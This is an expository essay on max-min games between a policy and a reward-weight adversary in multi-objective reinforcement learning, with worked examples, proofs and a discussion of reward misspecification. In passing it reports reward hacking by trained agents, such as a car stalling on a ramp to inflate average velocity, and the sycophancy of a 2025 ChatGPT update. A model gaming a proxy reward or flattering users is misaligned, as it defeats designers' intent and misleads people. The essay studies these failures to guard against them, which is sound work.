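# Games between a policy and a reward-weight player: equilibria in multi-objective learning and their robustness to reward misspecification

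## Several rewards, unknown weights, and the game between policy and weights

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number its designers assign to each event. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the designers supply several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety, because their goal has several parts. Often they can name the parts but cannot say how much each should count. One response is to treat the choice of weights as an opponent's move in a game. The learner picks a policy, or way of behaving, and the opponent picks the weights that give that policy its lowest score. Training looks for the policy that scores highest against this opponent. At the solution, a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. A policy trained this way has a guarantee against wrong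 weights, but the method's practical value depends on how far that guarantee extends to other mistakes in the reward.

### Driving as a decision problem

Driving is an early example in this line of work. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a highway driver as trading off following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for driving well.

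*Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) uses a small simulator of a car on a busy three-lane highway to show how hard it is to set reward weights by hand. The first reward gave 10 points per time step for driving fast, 5 for medium speed and 0 for slow, and subtracted 100 for a collision. The trained car drove fast and avoided collisions, but it spent all its time off the road because the reward included no penalty for leaving it. Adding a penalty of 50 for leaving the road fixed that, but the car then hit another car about once every two seconds. After two more rounds of adjustment, the car stayed on the road at medium speed without crashing. Syed points out that the same trial and error could be disastrous with a real car.

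The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. In the definition that Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. In the simulator a state is the position and speed of every car, and the actions are moving left or right, speeding up and slowing down. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each action. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted total of reward,

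$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

### From one reward to a vector of values

Suppose the designers write several rewards, called reward components, instead of one. For the driving simulator, Syed used three: ½ per step for not touching another car, ½ per step for staying on the road, and ½, ¾ or 1 per step depending on which of three speeds the car drives at. A policy has an expected discounted total for each component, and the list of these totals is its value vector $V(\pi) = (V_1(\pi), \dots, V_K(\pi))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the discount factors add up to 10, so a car that never touches another car, stays on the road and always drives at medium speed, which earns ¾ per step, has the value vector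 (5, 5, 7.5).

A weight vector $w$ is a list of non-negative numbers, one per reward component, that sum to one. It combines the components into a single reward, $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_K r_K$. Because expectation is linear, the policy's value under this reward is the same weighted sum of the entries of its value vector, $w \cdot V(\pi)$. Once the weights are fixed, this is an ordinary single-reward problem, and any standard algorithm applies.

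Two more notions make the later mathematics work. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

$$x^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Multiplying each entry of the occupancy measure by the reward for that state-action pair and summing gives $V_k(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x^\pi(s,a)\, r_k(s,a)$, which is linear in the occupancy measure. It is generally not linear in the action probabilities, because changing what the car does in one state also changes which states it meets afterwards.

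The other notion is the mixed policy. Abbeel and Ng build one by flipping a biased coin once, at the start, and then following whichever policy the coin selects until the end. The value vector of the mixture is the average of the two value vectors, with the coin's probabilities as weights. This has an odd side in practice: any one drive follows one of the two policies, and the average is true only over many coin flips. Syed shows how to avoid the lottery. Average the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture, and then, in each state, choose actions in proportion to that average. The resulting single policy randomises as it goes along and has exactly the mixture's value vector. (Averaging the action probabilities state by state would not do in general, since the two policies may visit the same state at very different rates.)

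### The game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player tries to maximise a payoff and the other tries to minimise it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, we can score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player who picks each move with probability one third has an expected score of ½ whatever the opponent does, and no other strategy guarantees more. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and ½ is the value of the game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every two-player zero-sum game with a finite payoff table has such an equilibrium if both players may randomise, and its value is the same whichever player commits to a strategy first.

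In the game over rewards, the learner picks a policy and the weight player picks a weight vector. The payoff is the weighted sum, and the learner solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{w} \; w \cdot V(\pi).$$

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, posed the problem in this form for the case where no expert is available to imitate. If every weight vector is allowed, the inner minimum has a simple answer. A weighted average of some numbers can never be smaller than the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when all the weight sits there. Hence

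$$\min_{w} \; w \cdot V(\pi) = \min_{k} V_k(\pi),$$

and playing the game comes down to making the worst component as good as possible, provided the components share a scale on which comparing them makes sense. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, add a caution about the minimising weights. When several components tie for worst, many weight vectors reach the same minimum, so the value of the inner problem does not single out one of them.

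Syed trained such a policy with the three driving components and no demonstrations. The car drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road, behaviour that had taken four attempts to reach by hand. Going faster would have made some collisions unavoidable, and the weight player could then have put all the weight on collisions.

Clean driving at slow speed has the value vector (5, 5, 5), whose lowest entry is also 5. The max-min formula considers only the worst component, so it does not explain why the car preferred medium speed to slow. The training algorithm probably explains the preference. According to Syed's analysis, under certain conditions the algorithm settles on a policy that does best on the worst component, with ties broken by the next worst component, and so on.

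### Three policies, solved by hand

In a smaller example, there are two reward components and the learner chooses among three policies. Policy A has the value vector (1, 0), B has (0, 0.8), and C has (0.4, 0.4). The components could be speed and safety, with A providing only speed, B only safety, and C a modest amount of each.

Played on their own, A and B each secure nothing, since the weight player puts all the weight on the component where they earn zero. C secures 0.4. But the learner may also mix. If it plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the value vector is $(p,\; 0.8(1-p))$. Raising $p$ improves the first entry and lowers the second, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet:

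$$p = 0.8(1-p), \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

The mixture of A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9 has the value vector (4/9, 4/9), so it secures 4/9, about 0.444.

The weight player's best choice can be found the same way. With weight $w_1$ on the first component, A earns $w_1$ and B earns $0.8(1-w_1)$. The learner can earn more than 4/9 by choosing A when $w_1$ is above 4/9 or B when it is below. The weights that minimize the learner's best reward are therefore (4/9, 5/9). Against them, A and B both earn 4/9 and C earns 0.4, so the learner cannot gain by switching. The learner's mixture earns 4/9 under every weight vector, so the weight player cannot gain by switching either. The mixture and these weights therefore form the equilibrium, with a game value of 4/9.

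| Choice | Value vector | Worst component | Payoff at weights (½, ½) | Payoff at weights (4/9, 5/9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 4/9 |
| B | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.4 | 4/9 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A with 4/9, B with 5/9 | (4/9, 4/9) | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

C is the best of the three policies taken singly, but the equilibrium never uses it because the mixture of A and B beats it on both components. A designer who tried one fixed weighting after another would not find C either. Whatever the weights, A or B earns at least 4/9 and C earns less, so ordinary training on a weighted sum returns A or B, with a tie between them when both earn exactly 4/9. Randomising between A and B makes the balanced outcome available. Byeon and colleagues note that in some multi-objective problems only a policy that randomises is optimal for the worst component. If A and B belong to the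 same Markov decision process, averaging their occupancy measures gives one such policy with the value vector (4/9, 4/9).

The table also shows that the cautious equilibrium mixture can earn less than A. If the true weights are equal, A earns 0.5 and the mixture earns 0.444. If only the first component matters, A earns 1 and the mixture still earns 0.444.

### Where the game came from

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and had the learner match an expert's total on every feature. Such a learner performs about the same as the expert under any weights, even if the expert is poor. In 2007, Syed and Schapire replaced matching with the zero-sum game between policy and weights, which allowed the learner to beat a poor expert or do without one. As Syed acknowledges, McMahan and colleagues had already set a policy against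 an adversary who chooses from a finite list of reward functions. Work on fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning arrived at the same formula without needing uncertainty about the weights, because its aim is to improve the worst component. For example, Byeon and colleagues suggest that a traffic light might aim to shorten the longest wait on any road at a junction rather than the sum of the waits. From 2024, researchers applied the max-min idea to training language models, where the components are typically reward models shaped by other people's judgements.

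### What can be wrong with a reward

Reward misspecification is any difference between the reward used in training and the intended one. When the intended reward is a weighted sum of components, the designers may have good components but the wrong weights. They may also have left a component out, or included one that measures, or has learned, something other than what they meant. Syed's driving rewards contain two of these errors. The first reward had no component for the road, and the second had all the components but penalized crashes too little.

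The game is meant to guard against wrong weights. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a traffic controller whose true goal combines short commutes with low acceleration, which reduces fuel emissions, but whose training reward gives acceleration too little weight. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 is an example from a deployed system. It made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it supports only the claim that a shift in the balance of rewards contributed to the sycophancy.

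The equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum reward despite this kind of error. By definition, it earns at least the game value under every weight vector the weight player was allowed to choose, so the designer doesn't need to know the true weights as long as they are among those vectors. In the three-policy example, a designer who trains on equal weights gets policy A, which earns nothing if only the second component matters. The equilibrium mixture still earns 4/9 in that case.

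The argument does not show whether the reward components are right. Pan and colleagues trained models to merge a car onto a highway, using average velocity as a proxy for average commute time. Smaller models merged, slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the merging car's passengers stuck. This increased both average velocity and average commute time.

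A component learned from human judgements can go wrong in a similar way. The 2026 paper *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* writes such a learned reward as $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is what people find acceptable and $s$ is a spurious feature that happened to be rewarded in the preference data. Strong optimisation then pushes outputs towards high values of the sum, where $q$ may be low.

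The spurious part need not be large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task with a very valuable final goal and an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching it. If the training reward gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the policy with the best average reward stays there forever, because the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state after reaching the final goal. A weight player can shift weight between components but cannot correct what a component measures. Worse, when a component overstates performance, the policy appears to be doing well on it, so the weight player moves weight to other components.

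The weight player cannot put weight on a component that is missing from the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people value and a limit on how much of them can exist together. The agent's reward mentions only some of these attributes. They prove that if optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum, because as long as one is above its minimum, the agent can lower it, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute and raise its reward. In their example, a recommender system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality, while its designers also value diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

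How bad this gets depends on the setting. The unmentioned attribute's minimum may be tolerable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss is unbounded only under further conditions, including that this attribute can fall low enough. Listing every attribute does not guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on their model and gives conditions under which a catastrophic training reward can exist even when the agent cares about all the attributes that people do.

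Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks. By their summary, training lowered the true reward for one of the four rewards with wrong weights and for four of the five with other faults. One of those four was a pandemic-control reward that ignored political cost. They classify that fault as using the wrong measure for a concept, but in the terms used here it is a missing component. The contrast is less sharp than these counts suggest, because one of the three apparently harmless weightings, in the video game Riverraid, also lowered the true reward when the agent trained for longer. Nine hand-made cases are also weak evidence of how often each fault occurs in practice. Still, most of the damage in this sample came from errors that no choice of weights could have repaired, so a designer who adopts the game has to examine those errors separately.

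## Choosing what the weight player may do

Before training starts, the designer has to choose the baseline for the payoff, the weight vectors the weight player may use, and the scale of each reward component. Each of these choices can change how the car drives.

### Absolute payoff, or payoff relative to an expert

The payoff so far has been absolute, $w \cdot V(\pi)$. The main version of the game in Syed and Schapire subtracts what an expert would have earned under the same weights:

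$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{w} \; \big[\, w \cdot V(\pi) - w \cdot V(\pi_E) \,\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi$ may be a mixed policy. (They write $\mu$ for the value vector and call the components features.) Nobody knows how much the expert earns under the true weights, but the learner can estimate the expert's value vector by averaging over demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of components.

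The value of this game is never negative. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same if the weight player commits first. Whatever weights it chooses, the best policy for them earns at least as much as the expert. Because the value is never negative, the equilibrium policy does at least as well as the expert under every allowed weight vector.

Suppose an expert in the three-policy example has the value vector (0.5, 0.2). The learner's best reply is to play A with probability 11/18 and B otherwise, which gives about (0.61, 0.31) and beats the expert by 1/9 on both components. The absolute equilibrium, (4/9, 4/9), is worse than this expert if only the first component matters. A designer who must show that a new system is no worse than the old one under any weighting would therefore use the relative payoff, with the old system as the expert.

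Without demonstrations, Syed and Schapire set the expert's value vector to zero, which recovers the absolute game. The guarantee then no longer compares the policy with an expert, so a game value of 4/9 could be very good or very bad, depending on what the components measure and where their zeros lie.

### What non-negative weights assume

If the weights cannot be negative, a situation that scores at least as high as another on every component must have at least as high a true reward. A designer who uses a count of crashes as a component therefore has to negate it, as Syed points out. Knowing that the weights are nonnegative lets the learner beat an expert, and Syed and Schapire tested how much this helps in the driving simulator. They compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's matching algorithm on two experts. The fast expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions, while the bad expert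 drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Expert | Expert's driving | Matching algorithm | Policy from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second, never off the road | Same as the expert | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second, never off the road |
| Bad | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second | Same as the expert | Medium speed, no collisions, never off the road |
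| None | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions, never off the road |

With the bad expert, the learner could improve on all three components at once, so it effectively ignored the demonstrations. With the fast expert, the learner kept the expert's speed and still hit a car every two seconds. Syed's explanation is that if the learner had slowed down, the weight player could have put all the weight on speed, where the learner would have done worse than the expert.

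The equilibrium condition does not explain the drop from 1.1 to 0.5 collisions. Nobody can drive faster than this expert, so the learner cannot gain on speed and the game value is zero, which copying the expert exactly also achieves. The improvement must come from how the algorithm chooses among policies with the same guarantee. A later experiment by Syed also suggests that this choice matters. It used three experts, each the best possible on one component and mediocre on the others, and two algorithms with identical guarantees for the same game. Averaged over 10,000 random weightings, policies from the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which adjusts the weights round by round, earned 19 to 39 per cent more than the experts, while those from a linear program earned 7 to 15 per cent more. Syed speculates that the first algorithm did better because it tends to break ties by the next worst component.

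Sometimes the designer does not know whether a reward component, such as staying in the middle lane, is good or bad. Adding a negated copy of that component lets the weight player in effect give it a positive or a negative weight. However, if the learner then exceeds the expert's total on the component by $d$, it falls short by $d$ on the negated copy, and the weight player moves all the weight there. If the learner falls below the expert on the original component, the weight player moves all the weight to the original instead. Since the game value cannot be negative, the learner has to match the expert exactly on that component, and the value of the whole game is zero.

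If the designer negates every component, the learner matches the expert on all of them, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Syed shows that negating only some components forces the learner to match the expert only on those. The learner may still outperform the expert on the others, but the game no longer guarantees any gain, for the same reason as with the fast expert.

Syed describes two extremes. With a single component of known sign, the game is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the expert is irrelevant. With one component for every state, plus all the negations, weighted combinations of the components can represent any reward function up to scale, so the learner knows essentially nothing about the reward and has to copy the expert.

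Negated copies make little sense when there is no expert to imitate. In the absolute game, a component and its negation together contribute $-|V_k|$ to the minimum, so the learner tries to bring that component's total close to zero, regardless of where zero lies on its scale. Adding both negations to the three-policy example makes the learner choose C, because C's largest entry is smaller than that of either other policy, even though C is the only policy that a mixture of the other two beats on both components.

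### How large to make the weight set

The policy that learned from the fast expert kept hitting cars because the weight player could give collisions zero weight. Few people believe the right reward for driving does that. A positive minimum on the collision weight would rule it out, and a high enough minimum would make it worthwhile for the policy to slow down.

Narrowing the set never lowers the guarantee, since the weight player only loses options, but it can make the learner less cautious. In the three-policy example, suppose the designer is confident that the first weight lies between 0.6 and 0.8. A then earns at least 0.6, and no mixture has a better worst case, so the learner plays A and its guarantee rises from 4/9 to 0.6. If the designer is wrong and the true weights are (0.1, 0.9), A earns 0.1, whereas the equilibrium for the full set would have earned 4/9.

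The effect of a bound depends on where it falls. No policy earns more than 4/9 when the first weight is 4/9, so any interval that contains this weight leaves the game value unchanged. Narrowing the first weight from the full range to 0.4–0.8 therefore does not improve the guarantee. If the designer raises the lower limit to 0.45, the learner switches from the mixture to A. The guarantee rises only from 0.444 to 0.45, but the payoff if only the second component matters falls from 0.444 to zero. A designer can find such abrupt changes by solving the game again with slightly different limits.

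The same thing happens in Ogryczak's example in *On Robust Solutions to Multi-Objective Linear Programs*, which has two costs to minimize. The undominated options lie on a line segment from costs (2, 6) to costs (7, 3), and the nominal weights are equal. If neither weight can exceed 0.55, the best choice in the worst case is (2, 6), as it is under the nominal weights. If either weight can reach 0.75, the best choice in the worst case is the balanced point (4.5, 4.5). The choice changes at a limit of 0.625, because the weights (0.375, 0.625) make the two ends of the segment equally costly.

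Ogryczak also works out the general effect of intermediate sets. If the only restriction is that no weight may exceed a fixed multiple of its nominal value, the learner maximises the average over the worst part of the components. With four equally weighted components and a cap of ½ on each weight, for example, it maximises the average of its two worst totals. Adding floors on the weights blends in the ordinary average. A designer can therefore choose an objective between the worst component alone and a single fixed weighting. If the original problem is a linear program, the version with limits is one too.

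People often find it easier to rank components than to put numbers on them. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, a paper from operations research, shows that if the first of three components matters at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, every allowed weight vector is a mixture of (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Since the payoff is linear in the weights, the designer has to check only those three vectors. The worst case is the smallest of the first total, the average of the first two totals and the average of all three.

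Ranking the reward components can raise the guarantee a lot or not at all. In the three-policy example, requiring the first component to have at least as much weight as the second makes A optimal, with a guarantee of 0.5. The opposite ranking still allows the weights (4/9, 5/9), so it changes nothing.

When several people disagree about the weights, the set can cover all their opinions. *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations* addresses decisions of this kind, with several experts and a worst case over a region of weights. Including an eccentric opinion enlarges the region, which raises the worst-case loss of any given decision. The case for the full set is strongest when nobody can defend a smaller one, because every limit is a claim about the intended reward, and the guarantee no longer holds if that claim is false.

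### Units and zero points

The full set looks like the choice that assumes least. But it treats the components' numbers as comparable, and the designer chose those numbers.

Multiplying the second component by ten in the three-policy example, as a change from metres to decimetres would, gives B the value vector (0, 8). The totals now balance where $p = 8(1-p)$, so the probability of A rises from 4/9 to 8/9. In the original units, the mixture earns about (0.89, 0.09), where it used to earn 0.44 on both. The learner plays B less because the larger numbers let the second component match the first with less probability on B. With fixed equal weights, the same rescaling would have the opposite effect, making the second component count for more and switching the choice from A to B.

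Adding a constant bonus to one reward component also affects the game, because it raises that component's return and makes it less likely to be the minimum. In ordinary discounted training on an endless task, the same bonus at every step would raise every policy's return equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

| Change to the three-policy example | Probability of A | Totals in original units |
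|---|---|---|
| None | 4/9 | (0.44, 0.44) |
| Second component multiplied by 10 | 8/9 | (0.89, 0.09) |
| 0.5 added to the second total | 13/18 | (0.72, 0.22) |
| 1 or more added to the second total | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Each component divided by its best attainable total | 1/2 | (0.50, 0.40) |

The careful driving that Syed and Schapire obtained without an expert depends on an offset of this kind. Their speed component never scored below the other two, so it could never be strictly the worst. Subtracting ½ from it gives all three components the same range and changes the value vector for clean driving at medium speed from (5, 5, 7.5) to (5, 5, 2.5). Speed is then the worst component, and the learner gains by going faster even if this causes some collisions. Syed and Schapire correctly describe the original result as the best policy for the worst-case reward given those features, but it is not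 evidence that a worst-case learner will be careful in general.

Decision theorists met this problem in choices where the state of the world is unknown and has no assigned probability. Their states correspond to reward components here. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, lists "bonus invariance" as a reasonable requirement: adding a constant to every payoff in one state should not change the choice. The worst-case rule violates it. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm whose every possible payoff in a recession is below every possible payoff in a boom. The worst-case rule then depends only on the recession payoffs. They also prove that the axioms usually given in support of the worst-case rule no longer single it out when the payoff ranges do not overlap. A rule that depends only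 on the boom payoffs also satisfies them.

The designer needs some way to normalise the reward components. Subtracting an expert's totals, as in the relative game, removes offsets, because any constant added to a component appears in both the policy's total and the expert's and cancels. It does not correct for differences in units, so a one-unit gain in speed still counts as much as a one-unit gain in safety.

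Dividing each component by its best attainable total removes the units. This is the proposal of *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, and it comes with a meaningful guarantee. The paper scores a policy by the ratio of what it earns to what the best policy for the same weights would earn, and takes the worst ratio over all weights. That worst ratio is simply

$$\min_k \frac{V_k(\pi)}{V_k^*},$$

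where $V_k^*$ is the highest total any policy reaches on component $k$. The reason is short. No policy can earn more than $w \cdot V^*$ under weights $w$, and the ratio of $w \cdot V(\pi)$ to $w \cdot V^*$ cannot be below the smallest of the separate ratios. Putting all the weight on one component attains that smallest ratio. In the three-policy example, the even mixture of A and B secures at least half of the best attainable payoff under any weights, and multiplying a component by ten leaves this unchanged. The cost is one extra training run per component to find $V_k^*$. (Regret is a close relative that uses the difference from the best attainable payoff instead of the ratio.)

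Ratios require a meaningful zero, however, and the totals have to be non-negative. The paper suggests first subtracting each component's lowest attainable value. The answer then depends on how bad the worst policy is, even if nobody would use it. Suppose we add a fourth policy with value vector (0, −1) to the example. After the second component is shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1 again, the learner plays A with probability 9/13 instead of 1/2. In the driving task, the collision score would be measured from an odd baseline, the score of a car that hits others on purpose.

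Syed shows that the tie-breaking rule can partly protect against changes of units. Suppose two policies have totals (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.8). Both secure 0.4, so the plain worst-case rule ranks them equally. If the units of the first two components are doubled, the policies secure 0.4 and 0.8. A learner that breaks ties by the next worst component would pick the second policy even before the change. Syed proves that a policy chosen this way remains optimal if the change treats all the components tied for worst alike and leaves the others above them. The three-policy example does not meet this condition because both components are tied for worst and the change affects only one.

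With any of these methods, the designer still has to judge which levels of speed and safety are equally bad. Where there is a natural benchmark, such as the current system's performance or a legal minimum, measuring from that seems easier to defend than measuring from the worst policy imaginable. The designer must also choose a unit for each component, perhaps by asking people how much of one component they would give up for a fixed gain in another. That is close to the question about weights that the game was supposed to avoid, but a rough answer may be enough if solving the game under several scalings gives similar policies.

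### Duplicate components

The game is much more robust to repeated objectives. Designers can easily include the same objective twice, for instance as two safety scores that turn out to be identical. Duplicating an entry in a list does not change the list's minimum, so an exact copy leaves the equilibrium policy unchanged. The weight player can split the weight between the copies in any way, which affects only how the weights are interpreted.

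An equal-weight average has no such protection. In the three-policy example, equal weights favour A over B. If the designer copies the second component and gives each of the three components a weight of one third, A earns 0.33 and B earns 0.53, so the average now favours B. The copy has unintentionally doubled the second component's weight relative to the first.

Insensitivity to copies is a standard axiom, called "column duplication", in the tradition of Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), an axiomatic study of rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that it is less of an advantage than it looks, and proves that no rule can combine it with four other plausible conditions. One is strong dominance, which requires preferring an option that is better in one state and no worse in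 any other. The worst-case rule violates strong dominance, which is why it ranks slow clean driving equal to medium-speed clean driving.

Breaking ties by the next worst component fixes this, but makes the ranking sensitive to copied components again. Policies with totals (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie under that rule. If the second component is copied, the totals become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and the second policy wins. A learner that may mix policies avoids the problem in this instance, because an even mixture earns 1.5 on every component and beats both.

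The protection also holds only when the copies are exact and on the same scale and the weights have no other restrictions. A half-size copy of the second component becomes the binding one and lowers the probability of A from 4/9 to 2/7. Limits on individual weights can undo the protection. For example, a floor of 0.2 on every weight gives a duplicated component a combined floor of 0.4. A training penalty that pulls the weights towards equality has a similar effect because it treats each copy as a separate component. A designer who uses limits or penalties should therefore merge duplicates first, or set the limits for groups of related components.

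## Checking that an equilibrium exists and reading it correctly

The payoff is linear in the weights and in the policy's occupancy measure, whatever baseline, weight limits and units the designer chooses. One existence proof therefore covers every version of the game so far, provided the task has finitely many states and actions and the weight set is closed and convex.

### The existence proof

The proof starts with the learner's options. A list of non-negative numbers $x(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state $s'$,

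$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a),$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$ and $P$ gives the probability of each next state. In words, discounted visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build their analysis on these equations. Because the equations are linear, the average of two solutions is also a solution, so the set of occupancy measures is convex. Adding them up over all states shows that the entries of $x$ always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the set is bounded. It also contains its boundary, which makes it compact.

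The weight vectors form a convex and compact set too. The payoff is

$$f(x,w) = \sum_k w_k \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r_k(s,a),$$

which is linear in $x$ for fixed $w$ and linear in $w$ for fixed $x$. Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 covers this case. In the form that Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010) give in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, it requires two convex compact sets and a payoff that is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. A linear function is both, so

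$$\max_x \min_w f(x,w) = \min_w \max_x f(x,w).$$

It remains to get from equal values to an equilibrium. Let $x^*$ attain the maximum on the left and $w^*$ the minimum on the right. Then

$$f(x^*,w^*) \;\ge\; \min_w f(x^*,w) \;=\; \max_x f(x,w^*) \;\ge\; f(x^*,w^*).$$

The two ends are equal, so both inequalities hold with equality. The first equality means that $w^*$ is a best reply to $x^*$, and the second that $x^*$ is a best reply to $w^*$. Dividing each $x^*(s,a)$ by the total for its state turns $x^*$ back into a policy.

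### Why the proof avoids action probabilities

The theorem cannot be applied directly to policies because value is not concave in the action probabilities. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 if it takes an exit and then, one step later, parks. If it exits with probability $p_1$ and parks with probability $p_2$, its value is $\gamma p_1 p_2$. Always doing both earns $\gamma$ and never doing either earns 0, so if value were concave, doing each with probability ½ would earn at least $\gamma/2$. It earns only $\gamma/4$.

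Byeon and colleagues point out this obstacle and avoid it by taking the equality of the two values from Park and colleagues, who write the max-min problem as a linear program over occupancy measures. The dual program finds the weights under which the best policy has the lowest return, and strong duality makes the two optimal values equal. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for randomising, keeps the problem concave, and strong duality still holds. Byeon and colleagues then apply the chain of inequalities above to policies instead of occupancy measures, which gives a saddle point, another name for the equilibrium pair.

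They also prove that the saddle point's policy solves the max-min problem. Their proof relies on the entropy bonus, but a shorter argument works without it. If $(\bar\pi, \bar w)$ is a saddle point and $\pi$ is any other policy, then

$$\min_w w\cdot V(\pi) \;\le\; \bar w \cdot V(\pi) \;\le\; \bar w\cdot V(\bar\pi) \;=\; \min_w w\cdot V(\bar\pi),$$

so no policy has a better worst case than $\bar\pi$.

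*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) quotes a minimax theorem that gives another way to repair the direct proof. The theorem replaces concavity with a weaker condition: for any two choices and any weighting of them, some third choice must do at least as well against every opposing move as the weighted average of their payoffs. Policies meet this condition because averaging two policies' occupancy measures with the same weights gives the occupancy measure of such a third policy.

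Both routes assume that the learner can use any policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves a similar equality for problems with a minimum on each reward, and it also assumes a general class of policies. A neural network of fixed size may be able to represent two policies but not their average, in which case the proof does not apply. Drawing one of several trained networks at random at the start of each run restores convexity.

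### When the order of play matters

If a condition of the proof fails, the payoff can depend on who commits first.

| Game | Learner commits first | Adversary commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Three policies, learner may mix | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Three policies, learner may not mix | 0.4 | 4/9 |
| Three policies, learner may mix, adversary must name (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 4/9 | 0.8 |
| Two criteria and a rival policy | 1/4 | 1/2 |
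| The same, with criterion and rival drawn jointly | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the second row, a learner limited to deterministic policies can guarantee only 0.4, by choosing C. This limit does not lower its payoff when it moves second. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, explains that the second mover always has a deterministic best reply. C cannot be part of an equilibrium, because A or B scores higher than C under any weights.

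The third row has a non-convex weight set, as when two advisers each propose a weight vector and no compromise between them is allowed. The learner's problem does not change, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. However, the equilibrium weights (4/9, 5/9) are not in the set, because neither adviser proposed them. Letting the adversary choose between the proposals at random, with probabilities 4/9 and 5/9, recovers these weights on average. A designer who cares only about the guarantee can use the hull from the start.

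An equilibrium can exist even when the adversary's set of possible rewards is not convex. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) studies an adversary that alters the reward function directly. In the paper's example, two actions give rewards of 2 and 1, and the adversary picks a number $q$ between 0 and 1 that changes these to $2-\log q$ and $1-\log(1-q)$. The possible reward pairs form a non-convex curve, but the payoff is convex in $q$, so an equilibrium still exists. It is at $q \approx 0.73$, where each action gives a reward of about 2.31 and the learner picks the first with probability 0.73.

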